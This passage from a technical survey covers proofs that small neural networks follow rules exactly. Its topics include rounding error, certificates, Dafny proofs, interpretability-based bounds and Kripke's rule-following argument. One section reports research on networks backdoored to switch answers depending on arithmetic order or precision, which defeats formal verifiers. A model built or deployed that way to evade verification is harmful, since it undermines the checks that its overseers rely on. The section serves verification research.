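For ten-digit addition, k′ is 40. If σ² were ten times μ², a 99% guarantee for one step on one input would take about 720 networks. Extending it to all 1,048,576 inputs and all 20 steps would take only about 2,070, because the required number of networks grows with the logarithm of the number of cases. That logarithm and, in the proof, the ratio σ²/μ² both grow with the length of the numbers, so the required number of networks grows roughly with the square of that length.

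The guarantee assumes infinitely wide networks, although the researchers also ran a check on a simpler task with 50,000 hidden units. The encoded training examples must be at right angles to each other, so that learning one doesn't interfere with another. The training data must include the individual steps of the algorithm, whereas the networks that MIPS analysed were trained only on inputs and answers. The length of the numbers is fixed, so adding longer ones requires retraining. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee applies to the averaged networks combined with the loop and the rounding, which the researchers supplied.

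### Training with discrete states

Another approach is to make the network use discrete states while it learns. In 1993, Das and Mozer built DOLCE, a recurrent network that treats its hidden state as one of a finite set of states corrupted by noise from inaccurate weights. It learns to recover the most probable state from that set. This approach only makes sense if the task needs finitely many states.

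*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) applies the idea to algorithms on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. After each step, every node and edge must be in one of a fixed set of states. Each node also receives a message from exactly one neighbour, so attention can't become diluted in larger graphs. Quantities such as distances stay outside the discrete states. The network selects whether to increase them by 1, move them or add them, and fixed operations do the arithmetic.

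They trained the network on graphs of at most 16 nodes and tested it on up to 1,600. One of the six tasks was breadth-first search, which finds a shortest route from every node back to a starting node. The table compares the discrete network with an ordinary one:

| Nodes | Ordinary: nodes right | Ordinary: whole graphs right | Discrete: whole graphs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
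| 160 | 99.6% | 66.3% | 100% |
| 800 | 98.7% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 1,600 | 98.5% | 0.0% | 100% |

The ordinary network still scored well on individual nodes, but it no longer got every node right in any graph of 1,600 nodes. The discrete network was perfect on all six tasks at every size. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed its discrete states, it did no better than the ordinary networks.

Discrete states also make a complete check possible. A node's next state depends only on its current state and one message, so there are finitely many cases. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked that every case matched the algorithm, which proves that the network is correct for graphs of any size. The proof applies to the trained network itself because the network uses the same discrete states as the proof.

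The drawback is that training has to supply the correct states at every step of the algorithm. The researchers also set the number of steps themselves, and the network can't do some simple operations in one step, such as averaging over all neighbours.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried training without the step-by-step examples only for breadth-first search, and none of the networks became perfect even on the validation graphs. The best ones used their states as labels for distance from the starting node. A network with k states could label k distances, and most of its correct answers were within that range. A network with only two node states and two edge states would have too few states to do this. They argue that perfect results from such a network on sufficiently varied validation graphs would imply that it had learned a method that works on graphs of any size.

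## Does the computer's own rounding matter?

Even if training had given the drifting counter a weight of exactly 1, so that it added exactly 1 at every step, it would eventually stop counting. This is because computers store a network's numbers with a limited number of digits and usually have to round the result of each operation.

### Floating-point numbers

Neural networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, the binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a string of significant bits, and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, equivalent to about seven decimal digits.

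With 24 bits, every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) has an exact representation. Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵, only even numbers do. So 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties picks the one whose last bit is 0, which is 2²⁴. A perfect counter that reaches 16,777,216 therefore stays there. In the shorter formats that save memory and time, it gets stuck much sooner:

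| Format | Significant bits | Counter gets stuck at |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 53 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16,777,216 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 11 | 2,048 |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 8 | 256 |

Fractions need rounding too. The number 0.01 has no finite binary expansion, so the 32-bit format stores 5,368,709/2²⁹ instead, which is about 0.0099999998.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time. A unit in a neural network may add thousands, and parallel hardware can add them in an order that varies between machines or even between runs.

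### How a sum can lose a hundred ones

Sah (2026) gives a more dramatic example in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, which writes arithmetic circuits directly into the weights of existing language models, without training. Some of the added weights contribute a term q and its negative to a sum of the model's ordinary terms. The two should cancel and leave the sum unchanged.

Suppose q is 2²⁴ and there are a hundred ordinary terms, each equal to 1. If the computer starts with 2²⁴, adds the ones in turn and then subtracts 2²⁴, each 1 is lost to rounding, and the result is 0 instead of 100. If it adds the ones first, it gets 100. Adding 2²⁴ then gives 16,777,316, which is even, so it can be stored exactly, and subtracting 2²⁴ gives 100 again.

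Summing n terms in any order gives a rounding error of at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. Here that bound is about 204, and the actual error is 100. Counting only the two roundings for q and −q would have given an error of about 2.

The terms in a real model are much smaller. For one of Sah's models, the worst-case bound on this error in a token's score was 0.0052, and the largest error he measured was 0.0000033. Errors of that size matter only if two scores are almost tied.

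### Proofs about a different network

Most programs that verify neural networks try to prove robustness, meaning that every input close to a given input gets the same label as that input. A verifier is sound if every claim it reports as proven is true, and complete if it can prove every true claim.

In practice, rounding can make a verifier unsound. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs to a trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. They conclude that a verifier must account for rounding both in the network and in its own calculations.

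Many later verifiers handle their own rounding carefully, but they bound the output the network would have in real-number arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such a bound doesn't guarantee anything about the deployed network. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help either, since the deployed network would still round.

The sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ shows why the order of addition matters. Suppose a verifier encloses each intermediate result in an interval by rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. If it adds 2²⁴ and −2²⁴ first, nothing needs rounding, and it reports a result of exactly 1. That is the correct sum in real arithmetic, but a network that adds 2²⁴ and 1 first outputs 0. If the verifier had added in the same order as the network, it would have found an interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results. So the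 verifier has to use the network's order or allow for all possible orders, and Szász and colleagues argue that this makes the problem much harder computationally.

An attacker can exploit the difference by making later layers use the 0 or 1 from such a sum as a switch that changes the network's answers. Szász and colleagues built networks with backdoors that respond to the order or precision of the arithmetic rather than to a special input. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Jia and Rinard's attack, by contrast, works only if the network and the verifier use different precision. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known bound, as one way to get guarantees that hold in deployment.

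Someone studying an adder they trained has no attacker to worry about, but a claim that a network is exact may still apply only to real arithmetic. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, 2026) presents a transformer constructed to perform one update of a causal-discovery algorithm exactly in real arithmetic. In practice, the transformer's output matched that of a separate implementation only to floating-point precision.

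### When nothing needs rounding

Running the ten-digit adder on all 1,048,576 inputs proves that its answers are right on one computer, with one order of addition. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the result of such a check holds for every order.

Every floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two. For each unit, we can therefore express all the products of weights and inputs, as well as the bias (the unit's constant), as whole numbers of some small step. The condition is that, for every unit and every input in the domain,

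M = Σ|wⱼxⱼ| + |b| ≤ 2²⁴

with everything measured in these steps. Any partial sum is then a whole number of steps no larger than 2²⁴, and 32-bit arithmetic can represent it exactly. No addition or multiplication ever needs rounding, so the order makes no difference. If the condition holds in every layer, the 32-bit network is identical to the exact one, and checking every input is a proof.

For example, suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −0.25, inputs 3 and 5, and a bias of 1. In steps of 0.25, the terms are 6, −5 and 4, and their absolute values add up to M = 15. The condition uses absolute values because the running total can get large even when the final sum is small. In the example with a hundred ones, the true sum is 100, but M is 2 × 2²⁴ + 100.

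The theorem requires every operation to use at least 32-bit precision and to round to the nearest number. It doesn't apply on hardware that silently switches to a shorter format, or with fast convolution methods that compute different intermediate values.

### When rounding can't be avoided

If M is too large, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a second, weaker result, which bounds the error layer by layer. Let h be the exact input to a layer with weights W and biases b, and let ε be a bound on the error in that input. The error in the layer's output is at most

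ε′ = |W|ε + γ(|W|(|h| + ε) + |b|)

where γ is about n × 2⁻²⁴ for units that add n terms, including the bias. The first part carries forward the old error and the second adds new rounding error, much like L and η in the previous section. If the exact output is further from the decision threshold than the final error bound, rounding cannot change the decision, whatever the order.

One of their networks reads Roman numerals and uses weights such as 0.01. Each term of 0.01 counts as 5,368,709 steps, so four of them exceed the limit on M. But the network's error is at most 0.0088, including the error it would have in exact arithmetic. Rounding the output to the nearest whole number removes any error below 0.5, so the network is right on all numerals from 1 to 3,999.

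The bound can be much larger than the actual error. For example, a network that calculates income tax is within about 2 cents of the right amount in exact arithmetic. The bound guarantees only that the 32-bit version is within $1.90, but when evaluated in one fixed order, that version was never off by more than $0.18 at any whole-dollar income. Most of this loss of precision comes from a bias of −30 that another term cancels with +30, which is a milder version of the problem with q and −q.

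Whether such a bound is useful can also depend on precision. Sah's circuits compute whether a column total produces a carry, and they can tolerate an error of just under 0.5. For totals up to 81, his bound is below 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the carries are provably right. In bfloat16 the bound rises to 1.43, and the guarantee covers only totals up to 28. In tests on 1,200 problems, one model's circuit was right 99.17% of the time in bfloat16 and always right in 32-bit arithmetic, while another's was always right in both.

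### What Spec2Weights certified

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the two results to 15 small networks and certified 12 as exact on stated domains. The tax network was only approximately right, and the other two handle noisy signals, for which there is no exact answer. The table shows some of the certified networks:

| Network | Domain | Largest M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 327,680 inputs | 1,279 | exact |
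| Day of the week | all dates from 1600 to 2399 | 1,297,920 | exact after a correction |
| Card-number checksum | all 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit strings | 44,405 | exact |
| Shortest paths | all graphs with edge lengths from 1 to 5 | 8,197 | exact up to distance 4,096 |
| Maze distance | all grids | 12 per step | exact for up to 1,398,101 steps |

The day-of-the-week network originally had a constant of 4 instead of 5, which made every date wrong by one day. For the checksum, 10¹⁶ strings were too many to run one by one, so the team checked the 145 internal states that the strings can lead to.

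The certificates also show where a network stops being exact. In the shortest-path network, the starting node holds 4,096 and all others hold 0. In each round, every node takes each neighbour's value, subtracts the length of the edge between them, and keeps the largest result if it is greater than its own value. A node's distance is 4,096 minus its final value. Values never fall below 0, so any distance above 4,096 comes out as 4,096.

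On a path with edges of length 5, the network correctly computes the distance to the node 819 hops away, which is 4,095. Bhattacharjee and colleagues correctly predicted, before running the network, that it would first fail at hop 820, where the distance is 4,100. The network had passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but those tests could not have revealed the problem, because no distance in such a graph exceeds 199 × 5 = 995.

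The limit of 4,096 comes from a constant in the network's design, not from rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, rounding makes the network wrong from the first hop. Between 2,048 and 4,096, float16 can represent only even numbers, so 4,096 − 5 becomes 4,092 instead of 4,091, and a node at distance 5 appears to be at distance 4.

The maze network also fails in 16-bit arithmetic. In a corridor of 40 cells, it first made an error when run for 684 steps in float16 and for 88 steps in bfloat16. One of its internal totals grows by 3 at each step, and after 683 additions it reaches 2,049, the first whole number that float16 cannot represent. The team had predicted only rough ranges for these failures and found the exact explanation afterwards.

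They also compared certificates with random testing by changing single weights in four of the networks. The certificates caught all 567 changes that made a network wrong on at least one input, while tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of them (7.4%).

### Why learned weights usually need the weaker result

For each of the 15 networks, a language model received a plain-language description of the rule and wrote a Python program that set the weights, so none of the networks learned from data. The certificates show that a network of a given design can follow a rule exactly, but not that training would find those weights. When the team trained the same checksum design on about 10 million examples, the network did no better than guessing. A trained network of another design, which checks completed Sudoku grids, got every test grid right.

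The written weights are mostly small integers or short binary fractions, which keeps M small. A learned weight such as 0.9837214 typically uses all 24 bits, and so do the activations it multiplies after the first layer. The exact product of two such numbers can need 48 bits, so a single product can exceed the limit before the unit adds anything. The first result then does not apply, and a proof that covers every order of addition has to compare an error bound with the margin.

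Rounding the weights to integers would lower M again. With its weight rounded from 0.999 to 1, the drifting counter meets the condition for all counts up to 2²⁴. But the certificate would apply to the network with rounded weights, and the trained network would still go wrong at step 33.

A learned network can have a comfortable margin without snapping. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113, and its losses on all the test pairs add up to about 0.0021. It therefore gave the right answer a probability of at least 99.78% on every test pair, which puts the right answer's score at least 6.1 above any other. Doing the network's internal sums in a different order could change an answer only if it shifted some score by more than 3.

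Margins are harder to guarantee for recurrent networks because each step counts as another layer, so the error bound may grow with input length unless the network rounds its state between steps.

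## Can it be proved that a network follows the rule on every input?

Even when rounding error is controlled, a proof must cover the network itself. The Dafny proof for the binary adder covers only the extracted program, but it can serve as a starting point.

### What the Dafny proof covers

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover, which checks that code meets a written specification. Michaud and colleagues translated the extracted adder from Python into Dafny by hand and specified that its output must equal the sum of the two inputs. They also supplied a loop invariant, a statement that holds before every pass through the loop. Their invariant was that, after the first digit, the carry is 1 exactly when either both previous digits were 1, or one of them was 1 and the previous sum bit was 0. Using this invariant, Dafny proved the program correct for all pairs of ten-digit numbers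 without running it on any of them.

The proof stops at ten digits, but a different invariant would remove that limit. Let Sᵢ and Tᵢ be the numbers formed by the first i digits of the inputs, counting from the right, Yᵢ the number formed by the first i digits of the output, and cᵢ the carry. Then

Sᵢ + Tᵢ = Yᵢ + 2ⁱcᵢ

At the start, every term is 0, so the equation above holds. At the next digit, the program reads p and q and computes a sum bit y and a new carry c′ such that p + q + cᵢ = y + 2c′. Multiplying this by 2ⁱ and combining it with the equation above gives the same equation for i + 1, so by induction the program is right at every length.

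### From the program to the network

To carry the theorem over, we have to show that the network's hidden state always decodes to the state the program would be in. The adder's hidden state is a point in a plane. We can choose four regions of the plane that don't overlap, one for each combination of sum bit and carry, and then prove three things:

1. The starting point lies in the region for sum bit 0 and carry 0.
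2. From every point in a region, and for every pair of digits, the update leads into the region that the program prescribes.
3. At every point in a region, the output rounds to that region's sum bit.

The rest follows by induction. The network and the program start in matching states, and if they match after i digits, the second condition makes them match after i + 1, whatever the digits are. The third condition then ensures that every output digit is correct, for inputs of any length.

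For example, suppose the sum bit is 1, the carry is 0, and the next digits are 1 and 1. The program moves to sum bit 0 and carry 1, so the update must send every point in the region for (1, 0) into the region for (0, 1). There are 16 such conditions, one for each combination of the four regions and four pairs of digits.

If the update shrinks errors, the regions can be discs around the four ideal points. With the earlier values L = 0.5 and η = 0.1, discs of radius 0.2 work, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The regions can also be convex quadrilaterals. For a given pair of digits, the adder's update is linear wherever none of its ReLU units switches on or off. If no unit switches inside a region, it is enough to check that the four corners land in the right region, because a linear map keeps every other point between them. In the best case, checking the 16 conditions would take 64 evaluations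 of the update, far fewer than checking every ten-digit sum, and the result would hold for numbers of any length.

The tight clusters in the trained adder suggest that suitable regions may exist, but Michaud and colleagues' proof doesn't include this step. Finding the regions can be difficult. They must contain every state the network reaches, but a region that is too large also contains states the network never reaches, and the update may give a wrong result from one of those. The proof then fails even though the network is right. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova avoided this problem in their graph network because its states are discrete, so each region is a single point.

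### Checking every input

Running every input requires no regions and no explanation of the network. In a recurrent network, inputs that begin with the same digits share their first hidden states, so we can compute those states once. Checking all ten-digit sums this way takes 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 updates instead of about 10.5 million, but each extra digit multiplies the number of updates by about four.

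When each position can hold more values, checking every input becomes infeasible at shorter lengths. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found that, for networks that read lists of numbers from 0 to 63, four numbers was the longest length at which every input could feasibly be checked. There are about 16.8 million lists of that length, and adding a fifth number would multiply the total by 64. If a network reads real numbers, its possible inputs can't all be listed. Even if we count only the values a computer can store, ten 32-bit numbers have 2³²⁰ possible bit patterns.

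### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Gross and colleagues wanted proofs that cover every input but are much shorter than a complete check. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers. The transformers differed only in their random seed. On average, they were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If a list contains 20 and three 19s, the 20 gets about 53% of the attention and the 19s share the rest. With the average copying strength, 20 then scores only about 1.5 points more than 19, compared with 21.7 points if the network attended to 20 alone.

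Each proof combines a calculation with a general argument. The calculation takes the network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy, and the argument establishes that this bound is valid for any weights. A wrong explanation of the network can therefore make the bound low, but it can't make it invalid. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

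The first shortcut uses the fact that attention computes an average. Take the list 50, 12, 31, 40. The network answers at the last position, so the proof keeps the maximum, 50, and the last number, 40, and fills the other places with copies of a single number from the list. This gives simpler lists such as 50, 12, 12, 40 and 50, 31, 31, 40. A mixture of 12 and 31 can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two does alone, so if the network is right on all the simpler lists, it is right on the original. If it fails on any of them, the original counts as unproven.

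Shorter proofs put bounds on parts of the network separately and add the worst cases, which can be wasteful. Suppose one part contributes 10y to a score and another contributes −10y, where y is 0 or 1. Their sum is always 0, but adding the two minimums, 0 and −10, gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the second part's average dependence on y into the first part before taking the minimums. In this example that gives the correct value, 0. The table shows some of their 102 proof strategies:

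| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Run only the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with regrouping | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Bound the parts separately, without regrouping | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

(The direct path is the part of the computation that bypasses attention.)

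The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 points, even with regrouping. The bounds also depend on how well the explanation fits the network. Among proofs that treat the attention scores as a single pattern, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose scores were closer to such a pattern.

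### How small errors add up in a proof

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In the product, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so approximating the product by this pattern alone leaves little out. Approximating each of the four matrices before multiplying would take less computation, but the error bound must then cover the worst way the omitted parts could combine. Gross and colleagues found that this made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the accuracy bound useless.

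For instance, if each of four factors can be up to 10% too large, their product can be up to 46% too large (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). The actual errors may largely cancel, but assuming so in a proof requires justification. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, the problem would get worse in deeper networks. They suggest estimates of typical behavior as a possible alternative to worst-case proofs.

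### Rival explanations of group multiplication

A proof can also help to compare explanations, as happened with networks that multiply permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Carrying out one permutation after another gives a third, called their product. With this operation, the 120 permutations form the group S₅. The network reads two permutations and has to output their product, so there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

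*A Toy Model of Universality* explains these networks with irreducible representations, which describe each element of a group by a matrix and can't be split into smaller representations. The waves used for modular addition are a special case. For S₅, we can place the five objects at equally spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, so that each rearrangement is a 4 × 4 matrix that moves the points. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for the inputs x and y, then scores each candidate answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for xyz⁻¹. In this representation, the trace is the number of objects that xyz⁻¹ leaves in place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4 because all five objects stay in place. The best wrong answers score 2 because two objects are swapped.

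Stander and colleagues found that the same kind of network used a method based on cosets, which are sets of rearrangements such as the 24 that move object 1 to place 3. A unit's output is close to zero when the product belongs to its set. When the unit is active, it raises the scores of answers outside the set relative to those inside, so the units together can eliminate wrong answers.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts describe individual units correctly but leave out how the units work together. The first doesn't explain how ReLU units multiply matrices. The second doesn't specify how strongly a unit responds outside its set or what its output weights are, and it omits the network's bias.

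In their own account, each unit corresponds to a pair of points from a set that the group rearranges, such as the five points on the sphere. For these five points, scaled to length 1, their formula for the score of a candidate z simplifies to

score(z) = R/4 − (5/4) · Σⱼ max(0, a_π(j) − aⱼ)

The numbers a₁ to a₅ are the points' positions along a direction chosen in training, and R is the same for every candidate. The rearrangement π = x⁻¹zy⁻¹ measures how z differs from the right answer. If z is right, π leaves every point in place, and the sum is 0. If the five values are all different, any other π moves at least one point to a place with a larger a, so every wrong answer scores lower. The margin is 5/4 times the smallest difference between two of the values.

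The inputs x and y affect the score only through π, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs, and one run of this idealised network is enough to check it.

The proof then sets an upper limit on how far the trained network's scores can be from the idealised ones for each pair of inputs. If this limit is less than the margin, the trained network must be right on that pair. The Dafny proof has no corresponding step.

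### What the proofs found

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared the results:

| Proof based on | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |

The accuracy guaranteed by the proof averaged 50.4% across the 100 networks, but it was at least 95% for 45 of them, and for about half the proof guaranteed nothing. Running every pair confirmed that the networks were right, so the low bounds come from gaps in the explanation or the proof.

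Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 clearly departed from the explanation. In some, the direction that defines a₁ to a₅ varied from unit to unit. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, so training had probably reached a worse solution. In others, units for some pairs of points were missing. The remaining 55 networks had an average bound of 91.7%, and about ten of them fell short of 95% despite having neither problem.

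A successful proof is stronger evidence for an explanation than a failed proof is against it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset-based proof may have been needlessly pessimistic. Intervention tests were less useful than proofs here. Stander and colleagues' interventions supported the coset account, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network for which that account could not be right.

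The new explanation also accounts for why networks learn one of S₅'s two related four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set has five points for the more common representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 units for the first and 100 for the second.

### Adding up waves as an integral

Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum in the way Yip, Agrawal and Gross described for modular addition in *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (2024). According to that paper, a layer of ReLU units does something similar to numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the curve's height at a limited number of points.

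The pizza method illustrates the idea. Suppose the ReLU unit with phase φ receives cos(s − φ), where s = w(a + b)/2, and contributes to candidate c with weight cos(wc − 2φ). If there were a unit for every phase around the circle, their total would be the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the wave that peaks at the right answer. A real network has a limited number of units, so its total approximates this wave. With 16 equally spaced phases, the error is less than 4% of the wave's height. We can calculate such a bound from the phases and weights without running the network on any input. Wu and colleagues report that Yip and colleagues used this insight to bound the error of trained networks in linear time.

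### An accuracy bound is not a proof of exactness

A proof that a network is at least 95% accurate on S₅ allows for errors on up to 720 of the 14,400 input pairs. Proving that the network follows the rule on every pair requires a bound above 1 − 1/14,400, or about 99.993%, because a single error would lower the accuracy to exactly that value. In general, a domain of size |D| requires a bound above 1 − 1/|D|.

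On the task of finding the largest of four numbers, a proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% still allows errors on almost 800,000 lists. The average network was wrong on about 13,000 lists, so no valid proof could have shown that it was exact. The longer calculation would only have brought the bound closer to the network's true accuracy, which was below 100%.

A low bound doesn't mean that the network makes many mistakes, as the group networks with a bound of zero show. It may also contain more information than the percentage suggests. Wu and colleagues' proof counts the pairs on which the trained network must be right, so it establishes the rule exactly on that smaller set. (They leave floating-point rounding out of the argument, so strictly speaking the result is about real arithmetic.)

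### Circuits with guarantees

Other recent proofs compare a network with a part of itself, called a circuit. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits that provably match the whole network. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, but it might stop matching the network if those inputs changed slightly.

Hadad and colleagues prove two kinds of agreement:

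- **Input robustness:** for every input within a given distance of chosen examples, the outputs of the circuit and the network differ by at most δ.
- **Patching robustness:** on the chosen examples, the outputs also stay within δ of each other when the rest of the network takes any values it could have on inputs from a given region.

To prove these properties, the method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and runs α-β-CROWN, a neural network verifier, on it. In tests on image-recognition networks that are standard in verification research, the method certified that the circuit and the network agree over the chosen regions. For circuits found by sampling, even tiny changes could break this agreement.

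The guarantee doesn't prove that the network follows a rule, because the circuit and the network could be wrong in the same way. It also covers only regions around particular images. Even within those regions, an output difference of δ could change the answer unless the winning score leads by more than 2δ.

Hadad and colleagues also try to make circuits as small as possible, but there may be more than one minimal circuit. In their example, the outputs of six components combine by XOR to give the input bit x₂. One component outputs x₂ directly, and two others output x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, which also combine to give x₂. The single component and the pair are both minimal circuits, since removing anything from either breaks it, but they suggest different steps for computing x₂.

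### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

*AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded Gross and colleagues' work. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters. Some are recurrent networks that read a list of real numbers and report the position of the second largest.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail takes two numbers as input and has ten parameters. Its output consists of linear pieces, so ARC could check each one. The network is right on every input in all but two pieces. In those two, it would have to weight both numbers equally to be exact, but its weights match only to about one part in 2,048. It can therefore get the order wrong when the two numbers are almost equal. From this mismatch, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. In this case, understanding the network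 proves that it does not follow the rule exactly. ARC also found weights of 1 and −1 that make the network follow it exactly.

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. The next one it studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that two of its 16 hidden units keep track of the largest number so far. If the units hold u and v, their update is approximately

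new u = ReLU(u + v)

new v = ReLU(x − u − v)

Let M be the largest number so far, or 0 if all of them are negative, and suppose that u + v = M. Then the new u is M, and the new v is x − M if x is larger than M, and 0 otherwise. Their sum is therefore the larger of M and x, which is the new value of M. By induction, u + v equals M after any number of steps.

This is the same kind of argument as for the adder, but here it is exact only for the idealised weights. If the weights in the first line were 0.99 instead of 1, a maximum from the first step would shrink by almost 9% over the next nine steps. ARC has not bounded the actual errors, which it expects to matter more for units with more complicated roles. Most of the other units also have dense connections that ARC has not explained.

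For this network, ARC wants an estimate of accuracy rather than a proof. The estimate should be deduced from the weights and be as good as random testing with the same amount of computation. Unlike a proven bound, it could turn out too high, but ARC would still consider it a major research breakthrough. In the comment thread *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader found that four of the network's units roughly track the largest number, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another worked out which units are active after each of the two largest numbers. Neither had turned these findings into an estimate of the network's accuracy.

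## Can a network that sometimes errs still have learned the rule?

A single wrong answer rules out a proof that a network is exact. But people also get sums wrong, and we don't conclude that they never learned to add. Whether we should judge a network the same way depends on how we distinguish a mistake in following one rule from correctly following a different rule. Saul Kripke raised this problem in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein.

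### Addition or quaddition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's argument at length. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Everyone has done only finitely many sums. Suppose that all of Jones's sums so far involved numbers below 57.
2. Define quaddition as the function that equals addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Jones's past answers fit both functions, so they can't show that she should answer 125 to 68 + 57 rather than 5.
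3. If she meant addition all along, some fact about her must make that true.
4. A general instruction in her mind isn't such a fact, because she could have understood the instruction in a deviant way too.
5. Her dispositions, meaning the answers she would give if asked, don't settle it either. Some numbers are too long for her to add at all, so her dispositions also fit a function that departs from addition only there.
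6. Dispositions include mistakes as well. Someone who always forgets to carry answers 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions fix the rule, then 28 is the right answer under a rule without carrying, and this person never makes a mistake.

Kripke's imaginary sceptic concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that they mean addition by "plus". Kripke found that conclusion intolerable, and philosophers still disagree about where the argument goes wrong.

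*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reports a 1984 lecture in which Kripke applied the same reasoning to machines. He argued that "malfunctioning" is not a physical property. A device malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to run. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some enormous limit and zero above it. A calculator that breaks down on huge numbers can be described as either a faulty multiplier or a perfect nultiplier. To say that it would multiply if nothing went wrong assumes we already know which program it is running.

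### What the weights settle

Researchers who can read a network's weights are in a better position than Jones's questioner. Once the weights, number format and order of operations are fixed, they determine the output for every input, including those nobody has tried, so researchers can look for deviations from the rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this when they predicted that their shortest-path network would first fail at hop 820.

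We can also identify hardware faults without mentioning addition. If a memory error flips a bit, the computer has departed from the specified weights and arithmetic, whatever rule the network follows. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued more generally that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function can avoid Kripke's charge of circularity.

However, the weights don't show which of the network's own deviations count as errors. The perfect counter, for example, gets stuck at 2,048 in float16, so it computes the smaller of t and 2,048, a function like Kripke's quus. Yet nothing in its weights specifies 2,048.

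David Lewis proposed preferring the more natural function. He called quaddition "worse by a disjunction", because it does one thing for small numbers and another for large ones. The standard objection, that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing hypotheses for simplicity, doesn't apply to networks, because researchers have to infer a network's rule from outside. But the proposal still needs a measure of simplicity, and the result can depend on whether we measure the weights or the outputs. The stuck counter's weights are as simple as counting requires, but its outputs follow a rule with two cases.

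Another approach is to appeal to the designer's intentions. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* argues that artefacts really have intended functions, so their malfunctions are part of the world and not only of our concepts. The training targets arguably give a network an intended function, and by that standard every wrong sum is an error. But the network already had that function before its first training step, when its weights were random. We can therefore use the intended function to identify wrong answers, but not to determine whether the network has learned anything.

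### When a limit excuses an error

Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from their use of it (performance), which also depends on memory and attention. Similarly, we say that an eight-digit calculator can add, even though it can't show the result of 99,999,999 + 1, because the same design with a ninth digit would get this sum right.

For a network, this excuse seems fair under three conditions:

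1. We can describe the limit without mentioning the rule, for example as "11 significant bits".
2. Relaxing the limit while leaving the weights alone removes the errors, or postpones them to the point that the explanation predicts.
3. The change doesn't itself supply any of the missing answers.
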